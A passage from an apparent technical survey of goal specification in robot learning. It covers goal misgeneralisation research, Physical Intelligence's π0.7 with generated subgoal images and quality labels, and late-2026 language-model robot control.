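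*RoboCat* (2023) notes that a policy can also rely on an irrelevant part of the goal image, such as the lighting. In relabelled data, the goal image also shows the robot's arm in its recorded position. The policy can then predict the next movement well by copying that position, but this fails if the user photographs a table that they arranged by hand. ROCKET-2 made a similar mistake when it backed away from a diamond to match its goal picture.

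A policy may be tested on goals that don't come from a robot's recording. *UniSkill* (2025) trained a comparison policy on goal images relabelled from robot demonstrations, then gave it frames from a separate prompt video, 20 steps ahead of the current moment. The robot's own movements might not be able to produce such a frame. Relabelling encourages the policy to use its goal during training, but doesn't ensure that it will interpret a different kind of image correctly.

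### Goal misgeneralisation

A robot can fail by smoothly doing the wrong task rather than by flailing about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

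The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always in the same position, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. Similarly, recordings from a thousand kitchens won't teach a robot policy to use its instruction if each kitchen comes with only one task.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, if necessary after a little further tuning. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost points at each wrong sphere. When they instead turned the agent's view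 upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

π0.5 seems to meet this condition for at least some moved objects, since Zhang and colleagues got it to reach them without changing its weights. π0 is less clear. Neither of the two blocks made it reach a moved object, and it may be unable to connect the name to the new position. By Langosco and colleagues' definition its confident reach for the old place would still count, because they don't require the agent to be capable of the intended task. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, partly because pursuing the wrong goal can itself make a system look incompetent.

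Ignoring a goal and misreading it are both faults in how the input affects the actions, and either can lead a robot to pursue a different goal. OpenVLA-OFT ignored its instruction, and asking for a different object changed nothing in 100 attempts. OpenVLA misread prohibitions by acting on the name of the task and disregarding the "not". π0 used the name of the object but went to a remembered place instead of the object. All three pursued a recognisable goal that the user hadn't set. A policy can also ignore its instruction without pursuing any recognisable goal, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

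The CoinRun result supports Lian and colleagues' advice to record several tasks in each scene, and even a small share of such recordings might help. But ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it gives rare cases little weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers training an agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible result in any situation. The paper proves that an agent can still misgeneralise when its average reward is close to the best possible, but not when its largest shortfall is close to the smallest achievable. In simulated grid worlds, methods with this aim were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy described by the theory.

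## Combining words and generated images: π0.7

LangForce and APT keep the goal as a sentence and change how a model learns to use it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead added more information to the goal in its vision-language-action model π0.7, announced in *π0.7* on 16 April 2026. The model's prompt can include an overall task, the current step, pictures of the near future, and labels for how fast and how well to work. GR-MG had already combined an instruction with a generated image, but π0.7 accepts more kinds of information and can work without most of them.

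### What each part of the prompt specifies

An example in *π0.7* concerns peeling vegetables. The table sets out its parts, with an invented description of the pictures.

| Part of the prompt | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | The whole job |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | What to do now |
| Subgoal images | The gripper closed around the peeler's handle | How the scene should look shortly |
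| Speed | 8000 | The length of the whole attempt, in time steps |
| Quality | 5 | How well to do the job, from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | false | Whether the current stretch contains an error |
| Control mode | joint | The type of motor command |

The task stays the same while the subtask changes as the robot works. Both instructions leave out details that matter to a robot. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify where on the handle the gripper should close, or at what angle. The subgoal images can show this because they include views from up to three cameras, one in front of the robot and one on each wrist. The front view is usually better for showing where objects should end up, and the wrist views for showing how the gripper should make contact with them.

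The labels for speed, quality and mistakes specify how long the whole job should take and how carefully the robot should do it, which a picture of the next few seconds doesn't show. The speed label counts movements, and most of the robots make 50 a second, so a label of 8000 means an attempt lasting 160 seconds.

This partly solves the problem of "close the drawer slowly", which a goal image can't express and which a policy may not have learned from sentences. Few recordings come with the word "slowly", but every recording has a length, so the model has many examples from which to learn how the number relates to pace. However, the label covers the whole attempt, so a user can't use it to slow the robot only when it passes the wine glasses. There is also no label for pressing gently, so a user who wants that still has to rely on words.

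### Learning from poor recordings

A policy trained by behavioural cloning copies the mistakes in its recordings, so developers often discard poor recordings. Physical Intelligence kept failed demonstrations and recordings of its own earlier models when training π0.7. The model still learns to predict the recorded actions, but its prompt includes labels for the quality of the work, so it learns what both poor and good work look like, and the user can then ask for good work.

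In an invented example, 40 recordings of shirt folding start carefully at the collar and 60 start by hurriedly grabbing the nearest edge. Without labels, a cloned policy starts at the collar 40 per cent of the time. Adding another 100 hurried recordings lowers that to 20 per cent. If annotators score all the careful recordings 5 and all the hurried ones 2, a policy that receives "Quality: 5" starts at the collar every time, with or without the extra recordings. It can still learn from the hurried ones how cloth moves and what to do when a sleeve slips.

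Physical Intelligence tested this with its laundry data. It sorted the recordings by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them, each time with and without the labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse, while the extra data could make a model worse if it was trained without them.

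The speed label is a form of hindsight relabelling, since a program can measure the length of an attempt from the recording afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar when they gave their policy the number of remaining steps. The other two labels take more work, because people have to score the recordings and mark the mistakes. They also share a weakness with relabelled goals, because a recording with a high score may include a clumsy movement that happened to work.

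When the robot is in use, the team always sets quality to 5 and mistake to false. For speed, it uses the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for that task, a target faster than about 85 per cent of the recordings. If nobody has recorded the task, someone has to choose the number another way. On tasks that need dexterity, the team can also strengthen the labels with classifier-free guidance, as STEVE-1 did with its goal, to make the robot work faster and better. The team used strengths of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

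Without further training, π0.7 did about as well as specialised versions of earlier models at making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, and it completed more boxes and more of the varied laundry per hour. By contrast, the TRI LBM Team's general policy had to be fine-tuned before it beat single-task policies on real robots. But π0.7 had the unusual advantage of training on recordings of some of the specialists it was compared with. Versions trained without such recordings, or without the labels, did worse on every task in that comparison, mostly because they were slower.

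### Why most training examples have no picture

Subgoal images appear in 25 per cent of π0.7's training examples, and 30 per cent of those examples lack the subtask text. Training also hides all the labels in 15 per cent of examples and occasionally hides individual labels in the rest.

Few training examples include subgoal images because the images make the training problem much easier. If the gripper is open just in front of a fridge handle and the subgoal image shows it closed around the handle, the model can work out the movement by comparing the two images, without knowing what a fridge is. Researchers call this inverse dynamics, which means inferring the action that links one frame to a later one. The team found that the model learned considerably faster on examples with subgoal images.

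If every example had a picture, training would do little to make the model use the words, as with the vision shortcut. The 75 per cent of examples without a picture force it to work from the text. Some of the examples with pictures leave out the subtask, so the model also practises working from the picture without it. CogACT had no such practice when Fang and colleagues removed its sentence.

Most of the goal images come from the recordings. A quarter of these real images show the end of the current subtask, which is also what the image generator learns to produce. The other three quarters come from random moments up to four seconds ahead. This trains the model on goals at different distances in time, which is necessary because a generated image may show a moment nearer or further ahead than intended.

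The team also had the image generator draw subgoals for many recorded moments and trained π0.7 on these pictures, which prepares it for the kind of visual flaws that misled SuSIE's policy. A generated picture can also differ from the recording, for example by showing the gripper higher up the handle than where the operator held it. Training on such pairs probably teaches the model to treat a picture as a guide rather than something to match exactly.

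### Drawing a new subgoal every four seconds

The image generator starts from BAGEL, a model that can edit pictures. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, which has about 5 billion. As in SuSIE, this approach uses what an image model has learned from the internet. Physical Intelligence trained BAGEL further on robot recordings and first-person videos of people, and found that the quality of the generated pictures depended heavily on how accurately annotators had marked where each subtask began and ended.

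On the robot, the parts work together as follows:

1. A person or a second model, called the high-level policy, supplies the subtask.
2. The image generator takes the current camera views, the subtask and the labels, and draws the subgoal images.
3. π0.7 takes the observations and the full prompt and outputs 50 actions. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and π0.7 then predicts again.
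4. When the subtask changes, or when four seconds have passed since the last picture, the generator draws new subgoals from the latest views.

If opening the fridge takes ten seconds, the generator produces a goal image at about 0, 4 and 8 seconds, and another at 10 seconds when the next subtask begins. Generating new images often limits the effect of a bad one and keeps the goal close to what the robot currently sees.

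Generating each picture takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, while π0.7 itself needs only one. The robot keeps using the old picture until the new one is ready, which on most of the robots means about 60 more movements. For just over a second after each change of subtask, the text may therefore describe the new subtask while the picture still shows the old one. The mixture of text and pictures in training should help the model handle this mismatch, although the paper doesn't test how often it causes mistakes.

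### Where the pictures helped

Because π0.7 can work with or without subgoal images, its developers could compare the two using the same weights.

In one test, the robot had to rearrange objects. π0.7 and its predecessors all did well with ordinary instructions, such as "pick up the spoon". The harder instructions referred to objects indirectly, as in "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or a request for the object one would use to eat soup. π0.7 did better than the earlier models on these, and better still with generated images. An image of the gripper at the spoon shows π0.7 which object the instruction refers to before it has to act.

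In the recorded data, operators put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Another test reversed this, so the robot had to put seven dishes in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did much better at this than the earlier models.

In a second reversal, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed the opposite direction. The generated pictures were critical to success. This is another case of the vision shortcut, since a view of a kitchen with a fridge and a microwave had always led to the same sequence of movements. A picture of the plate inside the fridge counters the shortcut more directly than a sentence does, because the model has learned to produce the movements that lead from the current view to the picture. This is only one task, however, and the other reversal didn't depend on pictures in the same way.

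On new short tasks, words alone did about as well as words with images. The tasks, for which Physical Intelligence had not collected any data, included pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. One likely reason is that such instructions are hardly ambiguous. There is only one fan, for example, and not much else to do with it. An image also adds little for spinning and wiping. A fan looks much the same after a quarter turn, so the image can show where to put the gripper but not that the fan should keep turning.

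Where the images helped, stating the goal as a picture may not have been the reason, because adding the images also brought in a second, much larger model with its own world knowledge. A language model that changed the soup request to "pick up the spoon" might have helped as much, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Nearly all the folding data came from a pair of small, light arms. Physical Intelligence then tested π0.7 on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The company had never collected laundry folding data on the UR5e. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which suits the larger arms better.

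To find out how hard this was, the team asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded shirts with this one.

| | Task progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The paper's main text gives the 80 per cent simply as π0.7's result, but the appendix shows that it came from the version with generated images. Folding was one of the tasks where these images clearly helped, so the model would have scored lower with words alone. According to the team, the image generator can predict how a fold on one robot would look on another, so its images show grasps that suit the new arms.

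The operators' figure isn't purely for first attempts either. It averages three attempts per operator, made without a warm-up, so the operators could learn from one shirt to the next while π0.7's weights stayed the same. Thirty attempts can't produce 80.6 per cent (24 successes would be 80.0 and 25 would be 83.3), so one of the published numbers must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the margin of error on the operators' score is around 14 points either way. The result supports the claim that the model was in the same range as skilled people, but not that the two were equal.

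### Coaching

π0.7 can't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when it is simply asked to. The job can take up to five minutes and has several stages, and the robot data contain no examples of it. But a person can talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", each of which becomes the subtask in the prompt. With this coaching, π0.7 could load an air fryer, empty one and toast a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly because they didn't follow the individual instructions well enough. Generated images improved π0.7's results further.

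The person who coaches also produces training data. Every new instruction comes with a record of what the cameras showed, what the overall task was and which steps had come before. Physical Intelligence used these records to train the high-level policy, which learns

q(next subtask | observations, task, earlier subtasks)

and can then take over the coach's role. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy in charge as it had with a person.

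This takes far less work from the person than a demonstration does. Toasting the bagel has about seven steps, including opening the oven, turning the knob and fetching a plate, so one session might take about seven sentences, while steering the robot by hand for five minutes at 50 movements a second would take 15,000 movements. The new data train only the high-level policy, so they shouldn't erase any of the robot's motor skills. General policies did lose such skills when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on new tasks.

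People set fixed schedules for STEVE-1 and V-JEPA 2-AC, but a coach can wait or repeat an instruction that failed. Coaching can't add a movement the robot is incapable of, however. If the gripper always slips off the oven knob, the high-level policy will learn only when to give the instruction to turn it.

### How new the new tasks are

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training. On unseen tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, the range is 60 to 80 per cent. That is high compared with most of the results for new tasks in earlier sections, but a kitchen robot that fails one time in four still needs someone nearby.

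Physical Intelligence also concedes that it can't be sure which tasks are unseen. Nobody set out to record a robot loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appear in the videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories. The training data may also contain a relevant movement under another label or as an incidental part of another task. The company argues that this matters little in practice, because a user only cares that the robot can do the task without new data.

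That is fair for the tasks tested. Why the robot succeeded matters more for predicting how it will handle a new appliance, since a robot that relied on having seen something similar may fail with a machine unlike any in the data. One experiment suggests that this concern is real. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data substantially reduced success on new short tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

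A further limit concerns the pictures. The generator works from the camera views o, the subtask ℓ and the labels m, plus random noise. If w stands for what the user actually wants, then

I(w; g | o, ℓ, m) = 0

where g is the generated picture. In other words, the picture contains no information about the user's wishes beyond what was already in the prompt and the scene. If the user asks for the cup next to the plate and privately wants it on the left, the generator has to choose a side, and may choose the right. An underspecified instruction then turns into an overspecified picture of the wrong result. A photograph supplied by the user could settle the matter, but π0.7 expects pictures from several of the robot's own cameras, including those on its wrists, which few users could provide.

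Such errors are also hard for a person to catch, because π0.7 gets a new set of images every few seconds while the arms are already moving. With SuSIE, a user could in principle look at each picture before the robot moved.

### How other systems took their goals in late 2026

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers through a test service. The company says customers can use the service to fine-tune the models with their own data. A month later, Google DeepMind released a competing vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

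That model takes its goals in words. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as turning vision and language into motor control and responding to everyday commands, which the user can change while the robot is working. The page doesn't mention goal images. Related models follow the same pattern. The inputs in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) are a text instruction, images and the robot's joint readings. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for a smaller version that runs on the robot itself lists the same three kinds of input, and its example of an image is the robot's view of its surroundings.

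DeepMind pairs its action models with a planning model, much as π0.7 has a high-level policy. The July 2026 version of the planner accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). A user could therefore show the planner a photograph of a laid table, but unless the system also passes the photograph on, the action model would receive only the planner's description, which may leave out details.

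General-purpose language models can now also control robots without a separate action model. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each of ten tasks, they had five practice episodes, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only their notes and code from practice.

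Each task had a simple, one-sentence objective, such as putting all the laundry from a chair into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The models rarely failed because they misunderstood the goal. They could work out a checkmate and play it on the board, or work out a sum and enter it on the abacus, and Astra had a perfect score on the abacus and the toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the machine, and they got only five dishes to the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

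Some of the objectives also leave out some of the criteria for success. "Water every potted plant with the kettle" omits the requirements that each pot get at least 60 millilitres and that the robot spill no more than 20 per cent. Practice may help a model with such gaps by giving it some idea of the expected standard, as π0.7's quality label does.

These models have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks models on an index of robot benchmarks, where language models took first and second place in November, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Playground sells evaluations of such models. It also notes that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

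A general-purpose model can also take a picture as part of its goal. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The result was very good after five rounds. Unlike with π0.7's subgoals, the user supplied this picture, so it could specify the angle, light and colours that the request left out.
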